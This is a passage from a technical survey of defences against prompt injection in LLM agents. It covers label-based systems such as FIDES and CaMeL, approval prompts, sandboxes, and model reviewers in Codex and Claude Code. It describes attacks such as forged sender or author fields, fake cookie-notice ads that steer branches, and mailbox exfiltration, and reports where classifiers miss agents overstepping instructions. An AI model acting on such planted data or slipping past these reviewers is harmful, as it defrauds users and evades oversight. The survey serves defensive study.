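label(call) ⊔ label(argument 1) ⊔ label(argument 2) ⊔ … = trusted

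In Biba's terms, low-integrity data must not authorise a high-integrity action. A separate policy for messages requires that every recipient be allowed to read the contents.

### How FIDES runs an agent

Costa and colleagues built these rules into FIDES, the system that Foerster and colleagues later adapted for agents that operate a screen. It works as follows:

1. Each tool returns its result with labels, which can differ between fields. An email's date might be trusted and its body untrusted.
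2. FIDES compares each label with that of the planning model's context. It stores any value with a more restrictive label in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, so the context keeps its label.
3. If the planning model needs a fact from a variable, it can put a question to a quarantined model. The answer goes into another variable, and its label is the join of the labels of everything used to produce it.
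4. If the planning model must see a value to decide what to do next, it can open the variable. Its context then takes on that value's label, which restricts its later actions.
5. Before each tool call, ordinary code replaces the variable names with their contents and checks the labels against the policy for that tool.

Step 4 is the main difference from CaMeL, where the planning model never reads a tool's results. A FIDES agent can read an email and change its plan, but it may then lose permission to make payments.

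### The invoice, with its labels

In the invoice example, the account number is in the supplier's email.

| Step | Value | Integrity | Permitted readers | Planning model's context afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | The request | Trusted | Anyone | Trusted |
| The planning model searches the inbox | The search call | Trusted | Anyone | Trusted |
| FIDES hides the email it finds | EMAIL | Untrusted | User and supplier | Trusted |
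| The quarantined model extracts the details | ACCOUNT and AMOUNT | Untrusted | User and supplier | Trusted |
| The planning model generates a payment | The payment call | Trusted | Anyone | Trusted |
| FIDES fills in the arguments | The contents of ACCOUNT and AMOUNT | Untrusted | User and supplier | Trusted |

The strict policy joins the payment call's label with those of its two arguments:

trusted ⊔ untrusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

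FIDES therefore blocks the payment. This stops variant B, in which the email contains the attacker's account number, but it also stops the payment the user wanted, because the supplier's real account number came from an email too and has the same label.

In their tests, Costa and colleagues used a looser policy for payments that checks the call's label but not the labels of its arguments. Under that policy the assistant can pay the invoice, but it would also pay the attacker in variant B.

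Both policies stop variant A, the forwarded mailbox. The planning model does not normally read the planted instruction. If it opens EMAIL, its context becomes untrusted, and FIDES then blocks it from sending the mailbox to a stranger who is not a permitted reader.

As with CaMeL, the developer can solve the problem for known suppliers by keeping a verified list of their account numbers, which would have a trusted label.

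### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with a fixed attack that names the agent's tools. On GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies off, and none with them on. Adding labels and policies to the ordinary agent also stopped every attack. The policies therefore provided the security, and hiding values in variables let the agent complete more of its work.

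These counts exclude attacks that only changed the agent's wording, such as by planting a hotel recommendation. The attack text also asked for extra tool calls, so the count of zero is little evidence about variant B.

The next table shows the share of ordinary tasks completed with no attack under way, using OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with labels and policies | FIDES with policies |
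|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |
| Average of the four | 84.0% | 44.4% | 60.8% |

Utility fell from 84% to 61%, a substantial loss, though Costa and colleagues call it modest. Most of the loss comes from blocked actions, since FIDES completed 78% of tasks with its policies off. Many of the blocked banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies are meant to prevent.

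### Why labels spread

The middle column of results shows the main difficulty with this approach. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's context influenced its output, so it is safest to assume that all of them did. Once the model has read one untrusted email, everything it writes afterwards is untrusted, including summaries, tool calls and saved notes. An agent that reads Slack messages is therefore soon allowed to do very little.

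Researchers call this label creep. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an extreme form, "label explosion", in which every piece of data eventually has every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. In ordinary software, a developer can track each variable separately, but a model processes its whole context as one stream of tokens.

That paper suggests replacing fixed labels with estimates of how much information an output contains about each source. Such estimates might help protect secrets, since a small leak is less harmful than a large one. They seem less suitable for payments, because an attacker needs to change only a few digits.

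*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) confines the problem to part of the agent's work. The main agent has a sub-agent read a web page, which lowers the sub-agent's label. The main agent keeps its own label as long as it does not open the sub-agent's answer. Unlike Willison's quarantined model, the sub-agent can still use any tool that its lower label permits.

### Restricted answers and endorsement

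Another remedy is to give the planning model a small part of the untrusted data. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The quarantined model outputs only yes or no. Passing that output to the planning model carries little risk, because a single yes or no cannot contain an instruction to forward a mailbox.

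FIDES records each answer's format in the answer's label. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list, while rejecting untrusted free text. Costa and colleagues did not use these restricted formats in their AgentDojo tests, so the results above do not show how well the formats work.

For the invoice, the quarantined model could choose one supplier from a list of 40 verified ones, and ordinary code could look up the account number. If the model were deceived, the system might pay the wrong supplier, but it could not pay an account outside the list. An attacker among the 40 suppliers could still benefit.

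The agent can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which changes its label from untrusted to trusted. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) added this option to FIDES in a system called Prudentia, described in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. If an email lists ten tasks that each need a sensitive tool, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls.

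Prudentia also tells the planning model about the labels and policies, so it can avoid steps that would need approval. On AgentDojo, it completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help and reduced requests to the user by a factor of up to 1.9. Kolluri and colleagues measured these results without attacks and assumed the user would approve every request. With a poisoned email, one mistaken endorsement could authorise all ten actions.

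### Tracking only what the model used

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tries to work out which parts of the context a response depends on. It divides the context into labelled regions and uses a "screener" to select the relevant ones before each step. One version of the screener is a language model that judges relevance. The other is a small neural network that uses attention scores, which measure how strongly each part of the input affects the output.

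RTBAS joins the labels of the selected regions into one label and hides from the agent's model every region whose own label is more restrictive. The joined label also becomes the label of the next tool call. If the policy forbids a call with that label, RTBAS asks the user.

Because of the hiding step, a screener's mistake can make the agent less useful but can't give a planted instruction a trusted label. If the screener wrongly leaves out an untrusted email, the model either can't read it or works under an untrusted label because of something else the screener selected. If the screener wrongly includes the email, the user may get an unnecessary approval request.

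In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. Without an attack, utility fell by 10% with the language-model screener and 7.4% with the attention screener. In the Slack environment, where many tasks depend on untrusted web pages, the agent completed only 22% and 33% of tasks, respectively. Zhong and colleagues refused all suspicious calls in these tests, but a real user could have approved some of them, allowing the agent to complete more tasks. On the banking tasks, RTBAS roughly doubled the running time and the number of tokens.

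The attention screener may do worse outside AgentDojo, because Zhong and colleagues trained it on 40 AgentDojo cases. Better screening also would not help with the invoice, because the payment actually depends on the supplier's email, and even a perfect screener would label the payment untrusted.

### Checking for the right source

Three systems from 2026 use more information about a value's origin than whether it is trusted.

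*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a value came from a source the user had in mind. Before the agent opens any outside content, a model reads the user's request and sets a rule for each sensitive argument. The rule can accept values from the request, from an authenticated sender the user named, or from the user's protected records, such as completed transactions. Ordinary code then checks that the value appears in an accepted source.

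If the user asks the assistant to pay the invoice from a named supplier, ROPE can accept an account number emailed from that supplier's authenticated address and reject one from a stranger. This allows the legitimate payment that the strict FIDES policy blocks. Like ToolFence, ROPE fails if the attacker has taken over the supplier's email account.

Lim, Chang and Lee (2026) observe in *SPILLWAY* that identities often arrive in dedicated fields, such as an email's sender or a transaction's recipient, while planted instructions arrive in free text. If the user did not name a recipient or account, SPILLWAY normally accepts one only if it appears in a dedicated field and not in free text, though fixed rules allow some exceptions.

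An account number from a past transaction can therefore pass, while one from the body of an email fails. A separate language model can restore some refused calls, since users sometimes ask an agent to use an address from a document. Before the agent reads anything, SPILLWAY also removes text that looks like an instruction or announces a change to a payee's account. The separate model is not allowed to restore a call whose target was in the removed text. Without this restriction, it approved a transfer to the attacker in a test where the user had asked the agent to pay a bill.

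SPILLWAY's guarantee assumes that the attacker controls only free text. An attacker who sends an email from their own address also controls the sender field, so an address in that field is not necessarily safe.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph of how data has moved through the agent's earlier steps. Before each tool call, it looks for paths from untrusted or secret data to a harmful effect and proposes a way to cut them. It also checks whether the user's request authorised the call's effects.

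| System | Test | Attack success | Effect on legitimate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROPE | AgentDyn, GPT-4o mini | 0.3%, compared with 49.6% undefended | 36.7% completed, compared with 46.7% undefended |
| SPILLWAY | AgentDojo, three models | 0% with the standard attack | Highest average completion under attack of the defences tested |
| PACE | Eight benchmarks, three model families | Lowest or joint lowest in 76 of 79 comparisons | At most 3 percentage points below an undefended agent |

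These figures come from each system's designers and from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems. In ROPE's tests, Progent completed only 6.7% of the tasks in AgentDyn, many of which require the agent to find a recipient in a tool's output. Lim and colleagues report that SPILLWAY completed more tasks than ROPE in all seven environments where they compared the two, and that some attacks got past ROPE in three of them.

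SPILLWAY's result of zero may overstate its protection, because one of its text filters recognises the exact format of AgentDojo's standard attack. Text from an attacker trained by reinforcement learning had an average success rate of 0.6%. That text was written in advance, so the attacker could not adapt to SPILLWAY during the test.

The tested version of PACE lacks the full guarantee because it can restore a call that the path check had blocked. In tests by Li and colleagues, most of the security gain came from checking whether the user had authorised an effect, and less came from tracking the data's path.

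### What noninterference means

The strongest standard property in this field is noninterference. For integrity, it means that changing untrusted inputs cannot change any trusted output. Suppose the assistant runs twice with the same request and supplier list but different emails in the inbox. If it satisfies noninterference and a payment must be fully trusted, the emails cannot affect whether it pays or which account it pays.

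In symbols, x ~ₙ y means that x and y look the same to an observer who can see only data with labels up to n. Noninterference requires:

if x ~ₙ y, then run(x) ~ₙ run(y)

Language models choose their words partly at random, so two identical runs can produce different results. Garby and colleagues therefore compare the probabilities of the results in their LLMbda calculus, the small programming language for agents described in the previous section. As its one exception, their theorem allows untrusted data to affect whether the program finishes, for example by causing a policy to stop it.

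They prove that this exception allows only a limited difference. If each of two runs has a 4% chance of not finishing, the probability of any visible result can differ between them by at most 4 percentage points. An attacker who can make the agent run repeatedly may still use this kind of side channel to learn a secret bit by bit.

The theorem holds however the model responds to planted text. A second theorem covers endorsement, in which a program deliberately accepts an untrusted value. Endorsement weakens the integrity guarantee but leaves the protection for secrets in place. Neither theorem shows that accepting the value was wise, and both successful attacks on Randori, the agent built by Garby and colleagues, relied on an endorsement.

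FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which is weaker than full noninterference. It tracks secrets that the agent copies into a message, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. For example, if an assistant emails an accountant only when a bank balance is negative, the accountant learns something about the balance from the email's arrival. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because full noninterference would forbid almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret.

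### When the labels are wrong

All these guarantees assume correct labels. The software compares labels but does not check whether they are correct, so a planted instruction with a trusted label has the same authority as the user's request. This happened in one of RTBAS's tests, where text supposedly written by the user contained a possible injection. RTBAS did not track the injection because it treated the user's text as trusted.

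Choosing the labels can be difficult even in a benchmark. Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to change a password if there is a suspicious transaction. The agent judged a transaction suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password. The policy allowed this because transaction amounts were labelled trusted. But whoever sends the user money chooses the amount, so a real attacker might be able to influence that decision.

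A system could also relabel a document as trusted after a detector finds no injection in it. Costa and colleagues mention this option but warn that relying on detectors can weaken the guarantee. An attacker who fooled the detector would gain the authority the labels were meant to withhold.

Tools can remove labels as well. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that sends a private message to its own user, then reads it back through a tool that labels all sent messages public. The invoice assistant could have a similar problem if another program copied account numbers from emails into the supplier list, because the attacker's number would then be trusted and pass every later check. ROPE therefore requires any value entering its trusted records to come from the platform itself or pass the same origin check as a payment.

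## Human approval, sandboxes and network limits

Commercial agents mostly rely on simpler safeguards than labels on data. Developers make the agent ask the user before an important action, or confine it to limit the damage from a bad action. Most of these safeguards are older than language models, and developers can add them to existing agents.

### What each safeguard limits

| Safeguard | What it limits | What an attacker can still do |
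|---|---|---|
| Approval before important actions | Actions the user would refuse | Get the user to approve a harmful action |
| Isolated file system | Which files the agent can read or change | Misuse any file inside the boundary |
| List of permitted network destinations | Where the agent can connect | Send data through a permitted service |
| Separate or logged-out account | The data, money and sign-ins within reach | Misuse whatever the separate account holds |
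| Short-lived credentials | How long a stolen key works | Use the key before it expires |

A sandbox is an isolated environment for running programs, usually with its own limits on files and network connections. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why an agent needs both limits. Without the network limit, a deceived agent could send out the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers. Without the file limit, it could tamper with files to escape the sandbox and reach the network. Anthropic warns that even with both limits, any sandbox that allows some outgoing connections can still leak data the agent can read.

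Limiting an agent's access to accounts reduces what it can leak. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) recommends a logged-out mode for tasks such as holiday research, because an agent that hasn't signed in to a mailbox cannot forward the emails in it. The invoice assistant needs the mailbox and a bank account, but its owner could give it a separate bank account that holds only enough for one month's payments.

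Short-lived credentials would have helped Cline, because a publishing token that expired after an hour would have given the thief only that hour.

### Chrome's browser agent

The planning model in Google's browser agent, Gemini in Chrome, reads web pages, so planted text can reach it. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the layers of defense Google built around the model.

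A second model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. Google based the idea partly on Willison's two-model pattern and CaMeL. The critic receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, so planted text cannot reach it directly. The veto still depends on a model's judgement, so the critic may miss a bad action.

Chrome also limits the agent to certain origins. An origin is roughly a website's address, and browsers have long used origins to stop one site from reading another's data. Google's design has one list of origins the agent may read and another of origins where it may also click and type. Chrome withholds content from every other origin, including advertisements embedded in a permitted page. Ordinary software enforces the lists, but a variant of the critic decides whether a new site is relevant enough to add.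 The first release tracked only the origins where the agent may act.

Confirmation prompts can also be triggered by either a fixed rule or a model's judgement. Chrome checks addresses against a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and asks the user before the agent opens one. For purchases and messages, Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause" first, so the prompt may depend on a model recognising that the action is important. Another fixed check restricts model-written web addresses to known public ones, because an address can contain stolen data, as it did in EchoLeak.

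Google Cloud later described the same critic and origin limits for Chrome's "auto browse" feature. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, a paper by outside researchers, shows why such limits matter. It reports a successful theft of data across sites in OpenAI's Atlas browser. It also reports that the conditions for the attack existed in Chrome with Gemini and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, though an attack there would still require a successful prompt injection.

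### ChatGPT and Codex

Atlas was due to stop working on 9 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, and OpenAI moved its agent functions into ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. The ChatGPT desktop app now has a browser that keeps its sign-ins separate from the user's Chrome profile. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT asks by default before using each new website in that browser. Users can connect the agent to Chrome to give it their existing sign-ins, but they then lose that separation.

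ChatGPT can also use a remote "cloud browser". OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* states that at launch this browser could not sign in to websites or complete payments, which would have prevented both invoice attacks but also the invoice task itself. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes a later version that can return to sites where the user has signed in. By default, it still asks the user before visiting a site, and it asks separately before consequential actions.

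To stop leaks through web addresses, ChatGPT opens an address automatically only if a web crawler with no access to users' conversations has already recorded that exact address. An address that contains somebody's private data is unlikely to be in the crawler's index. If the comparison, which needs no model, finds no match, ChatGPT tries another site or shows the user a warning. OpenAI first considered a list of trusted sites. The main objection in OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) is that a trusted site may redirect the browser to an untrusted one.

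OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, a stricter option, for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. It limits browsing to stored copies of pages and switches off agent mode and several other features. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) calls these restrictions deterministic, meaning they hold whatever the model generates. However, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* notes that the setting does not affect Codex's network access, and that organisations' administrators decide which connected apps remain available.

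OpenAI's Codex has a sandbox that limits what it can do and an approval policy that determines when it must request approval. By default, Codex can edit files in its working folder but cannot use the network. When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI allows expected network destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

Since April 2026, a second model has been able to take the user's place in answering Codex's requests to leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with figures from use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after three.

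The reviewing model also refused 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections designed to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. But testers found ways to mislead it, and Trębacz and colleagues do not expect such reviewers to ever provide deterministic guarantees.

### Claude Code

The coding agent Claude Code used to ask its user for approval before running most commands. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode", in which a model replaces the user as the approver, the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

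Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the order of the checks. Fixed rules allow the agent to read files and to edit those in the project folder. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, which is itself a language model. Ordinary software removes tool results and the agent's own explanations from the classifier's input, so it receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. This prevents a planted instruction from reaching the classifier directly, and the agent can't use its explanations to persuade it.

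In tests of the original version, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' ordinary work. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For instance, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

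Anthropic also hired a company called Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection on three recent Claude models in auto mode. The company made 720 attempts on each model, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence for auto mode, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the same models with no permission checks. The attacks were also fixed in advance and had been optimised against an older Claude model.

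Claude Code users can add a sandbox, which the operating system enforces, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*. The sandbox covers only shell commands, so built-in file tools and connected MCP servers run outside it. Users can isolate those too by running the whole program in a container or a virtual machine.

### How carefully people review requests

OpenAI and Anthropic both justify having a model review an agent's requests instead of the user by arguing that people get tired of approving them. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

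A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. OpenAI's reviewing model, which doesn't get tired, approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had also approved.

An experiment by Anthropic is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them that it was measuring how they handled permission prompts. Once per session, the software replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

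Fatigue would produce that decline, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because about five in six testers approved the command even early on. Some may not have understood it, and others may not have cared because they were working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. The study probably exaggerates how careless people are with their own computers. Anthropic also used it to support a change to its own product, so independent replication would be valuable.

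Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is harder to interpret because people choose the mode themselves, and those who approve actions manually may be doing different work.

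Frequent approval prompts also lead people to remove this safeguard. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set rules that let certain shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of Codex users at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". Such a rule removes most of the protection, since a Python program can do almost anything.

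### What the user can tell from a prompt

Even a more attentive user would struggle with many approval prompts, because they show what the agent will do but not why. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes an approval card that identifies the app and the proposed action. For the invoice assistant, such a card might show a payment of 1,200 to the supplier, with an account number. The card would look right because the user asked for a payment to that supplier.

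To detect variant B, the user would need to know that the account number came from yesterday's email and differs from the one used in November. Few people remember a supplier's account number. If the user opens the email to compare, the numbers match, because the attacker wrote it.

Automated reviewers can have the same problem. Anthropic accepts that its classifier, which never sees tool results, can't tell whether a value the user never mentioned came from one of those results or the agent made it up. Not seeing the results also protects the classifier from text planted in them. A person reading an approval prompt that doesn't show where the value came from lacks that protection, because they may already have read the misleading email.

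A system that labels data, as CaMeL and FIDES do, could include the data's origin in the approval prompt. ChatGPT already does something similar for outgoing data. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a safeguard called Safe Url, which detects when the agent would send information from the conversation to a third party. ChatGPT then either blocks the transmission or shows the user that information and asks for confirmation. A user can recognise their own home address in a web link much more easily than they can spot a false account number.

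### The two invoice attacks

Approval has a reasonable chance of stopping variant A, the forwarded mailbox, because the user asked for a payment and would not expect a request to send an email. The attack can still succeed if the user approves out of habit or has already allowed every action by the email app. It also succeeds if the data leaves by a route that triggers no prompt, such as the image request in EchoLeak.

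A network limit stops variant A only if the assistant has to connect to a forbidden destination to send out the mailbox. Suppose the assistant may connect only to the bank and the company's mail server. If the planted text leads it to upload the mailbox to the attacker's website, the connection fails. If it instead forwards the messages by email, it connects only to the mail server, which has to be allowed because the assistant reads the inbox there. The mail server then delivers the messages to the stranger. To prevent this, the company has to restrict recipients at the mail server or give the assistant a credential that can read email but not send it.

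Neither safeguard offers much protection against variant B. The approval prompt looks correct, so the user approves the payment. The assistant then connects to the bank, which is a permitted destination, and sends the same kind of request it would send for a genuine invoice. A file sandbox doesn't help because the attacker needs no file, and a short-lived credential doesn't help because it is valid when the assistant pays. A separate bank account does limit the loss to its balance.

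Chrome's critic would probably also approve the payment, since the user asked to pay the supplier. Lockdown Mode would prevent an agent from paying through a website, but OpenAI acknowledges that planted text can still cause an incorrect answer. If the user asks ChatGPT for the account number on the invoice, is given the attacker's number and pays by hand, the attacker still gets the money.

### Whether approval makes someone accountable

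A defender of approval prompts could reply that they also serve to assign responsibility. When a person approves each payment, the company has a record of who is answerable for it.

A record of who clicked doesn't establish whether that person could have known something was wrong. If the approval prompt contained only details that looked correct, blaming the user for variant B would be unfair and would not prevent the next case. It might even discourage the developer from building a check that would. The Frontier Model Forum says that prompts people click through may create an "illusion of oversight". In Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation, human approval gave little protection without a monitor.

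Human approval makes someone meaningfully accountable when requests are rare and clear, and the reviewer can check the facts without relying on the agent or on what it read.

How often an agent asks the user for approval depends partly on its design. In OpenAI's illustration, asking about every action outside the sandbox would have meant 720 interruptions. Having a model review those actions reduced the interruptions to 3, but no person saw the 713 actions the model approved.

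People also seem to review more carefully when they understand what they are deciding. Claude Code's users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Many of those rejections are probably disagreements about how to do the work rather than security concerns, but they show that users read the plans.

Independent checking is the hardest condition to meet, because a false statement in an email can mislead a careful person as easily as a model. The company that owns the invoice assistant could require approval only when a supplier's account is new or has changed. The approval request would show the old and new account numbers, with a note that the new one came from an email. An employee would call the supplier at a number the company already had before approving the payment. There might be a few such requests a month, and the company could fairly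 hold an employee responsible for approving one without making the call.

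## Attacks that remain when planted orders are blocked

An agent can follow its user's plan exactly and still pay a thief. CaMeL fixes the sequence of actions before the agent reads anything, so outsiders cannot add an action, but they still supply many of the facts the plan depends on. *SPA* (2026) points out that an attacker can change one of those facts without planting an instruction. A false invoice with the attacker's account number contains only data, so there is no order for a model to ignore or a filter to find.

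Four kinds of harm remain possible:

| What the attacker achieves | Example with the invoice assistant | Why a fixed plan allows it |
|---|---|---|
| A false value | The email contains the attacker's account number | The plan already includes a payment |
| A false choice between permitted branches | The plan is to pay only approved invoices, and a forged note makes this one look approved | Both paying and waiting are in the plan |
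| A leak through an indirect signal | The assistant visits the supplier's website only if a rival has made an offer, so the visit reveals the rival | The visit is in the plan and sends no private text |
| Misleading text | The assistant reports that the supplier has changed banks, and the user pays by hand | The assistant makes no harmful tool call |

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) defines "judgment integrity" as the property that hostile content does not bias an agent's conclusions. It finds that Progent, which checks tool calls against a policy, does nothing to protect it. It rates CaMeL as fully enforcing instruction and data-flow integrity, but this rating describes CaMeL's design and assumes accurate tags and good policies.

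### Forging facts that the agent trusts

A tool result usually mixes facts from a service with text from outsiders. In an email, for example, the mail service supplies the sender's address, and the sender writes the body. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker can pass off part of the body as a fact from the service by imitating the formatting that separates one piece of data from the next. The model then misreads where the outsider's text ends.

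The difference from an ordinary injection can be written in symbols. Let I be the instructions, T the facts from the service, U the text that outsiders can write, and A the attacker's addition to that text. In an ordinary injection, the model responds as though A were one of its instructions:

model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I + A, T, U)

In agent data injection, it responds as though A were one of the trusted facts:

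model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I, T + A, U)

In these attacks, the agent keeps working on the user's task. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to apply a fix from a discussion thread, but only one suggested by the project's maintainer. The agent follows this sensible precaution, but if an attacker has forged the maintainer's name on a comment, the agent runs the attacker's command because it appears to come from the maintainer.

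Choi and colleagues demonstrated the attack on these products:

| Forged fact | Products | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A button's identifier, in a product review | Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity, and the open-source Nanobrowser | An agent summarising reviews clicks "Buy Now" |
| A comment's author | Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI | The agent runs a stranger's command |
| The record of an earlier tool call | Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI | The agent merges malicious code after reviewing a harmless substitute |
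| An email's sender | ChatGPT and Claude | The agent names the wrong person as the sender |
| A Slack message's author | Claude Code | The agent attributes the attacker's message to an administrator |

The button attack failed against OpenAI's Atlas browser, which gave each element of a page a random identifier that the attacker could not predict.

Approval prompts offered little protection. Claude in Chrome asked before clicking, but its prompt did not say which button it would click. The coding agents asked before running a command, but Claude Code's prompt repeated the attacker's false claim that the maintainer had suggested the command, and presented it as the agent's own finding.

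#### Results with defences in place

Choi and colleagues added 108 of these attacks to AgentDojo and tested them on an agent using GPT-5.2. The benchmark's 935 ordinary injections succeeded 0.2% of the time with no added defence, and never more than 0.7% with one. The new attacks did far better:

| Defence | What it does | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Relies on the model's training | 49.1% |
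| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Looks for planted instructions in incoming text | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Uses a model to judge whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Makes a plan before reading outside text | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Adds an unpredictable tag to the name of each field | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | Keeps outside text away from the planning model | 25.0% |
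| CaMeL with policies | Also checks where values came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Checks each tool call against a policy | 22.2% |
| CaMeL in strict mode | Also tracks what influenced each decision | 0% |

Prompt Guard flagged none of the 108 attacks, though it caught about a third of the ordinary injections. AlignmentCheck allowed 94 and referred 14 to a person, but gave the correct reason for only one referral. This is unsurprising, because the agent's actions fit the user's request and only the facts behind them were false.

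CaMeL with policies stopped only two more attacks than CaMeL without them. Choi and colleagues traced this to a bug, which they reported to CaMeL's designers. The software dropped the "untrusted" tag when the quarantined model extracted a value, so the policies couldn't recognize the value as untrusted. The 23.1% figure is therefore stronger evidence about one version of the software than about the design.

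Strict mode stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% with no defense. It completed 83.3% with random field names and 81.4% with Progent. Most of the attacks that got past random field names added a whole false entry to a list, such as an extra transaction that the agent then included in a total.

These results come from one model and a fixed set of attacks, so an attacker who adapted to each defence might do better. The attacker also has to know how the agent formats its data. The format is easy to learn for software that runs on the user's own machine and harder for a cloud service, although the researchers worked it out for every product they attacked.

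In the invoice assistant, ROPE can accept an account number if it comes from the supplier's authenticated address. That check works when ordinary software takes the address from the mail service's own record. If a model reads the whole email and reports who sent it, a forged sender may pass the check.

Choi and colleagues reported their findings to the companies before publication. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied. Choi told The Hacker News in July 2026 that the three large companies had confirmed the attack was valid, but that the team had "not been informed of any fix, whether shipped or planned". The site's staff knew of no public report of anyone using the attack outside research.

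### Steering an agent between permitted branches

In the version of CaMeL that operates a screen, the planning model writes every branch of the plan in advance, but the screen's contents determine which branch runs. Foerster and colleagues use "branch steering" to mean an attack that shows the agent something false to send it down a harmful branch of its own plan.

In the main example, the attacker buys an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice. The program queries the vision model for the notice's position, the model returns the advertisement's position, and the agent clicks on it and lands on the attacker's website. Every step is in the plan. Almost any web task includes dismissing cookie notices, so the attacker needs to know very little about what the user asked for.

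A second attack altered the pixels of an advertising banner on a medical website. The user wanted a database of natural products, but the altered banner caused the vision model to choose a link to a particular drug elsewhere on the page. The model also produced the plausible explanation that the drug was a natural product. The researchers needed access to the model's weights to create this image.

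#### Two checks on what the agent sees

Foerster and colleagues tested two ways to catch false observations. In the first, a model compares the vision model's answer with the underlying structure of the web page, where an advertisement may carry a label that the screenshot does not show. In the second, an independent vision model checks the screenshot and the original answer for signs of deception.

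| Check | Fake cookie notices flagged | Harmless tasks with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the page's structure | 6 of 10 | 4 of 17 |
| Addition of a second vision model | 5 of 10 | 3 of 17 |

The two detection rates are not comparable because the researchers tested the second model on a more advanced advertisement whose designer could also control part of the page's structure. Ten runs also give only a rough estimate, since six detections are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

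Nearly all the false alarms occurred when the checks flagged genuine cookie notices as fake. When the agent had five attempts, each check raised at least one false alarm on three of the eight web tasks. The altered banner evaded even the stronger setup because neither the page nor the vision model's explanation looked suspicious. Adding the second vision model raised token use to 6.57 times that of an undefended agent, compared with 1.88 times without either check.

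More encouragingly, some attacks failed because the program had asked specifically for a button, and the attacker's advertisement could contain only an image and a link. Asking narrower questions about the screen might therefore help, with little downside.

#### How much harm a false branch can do

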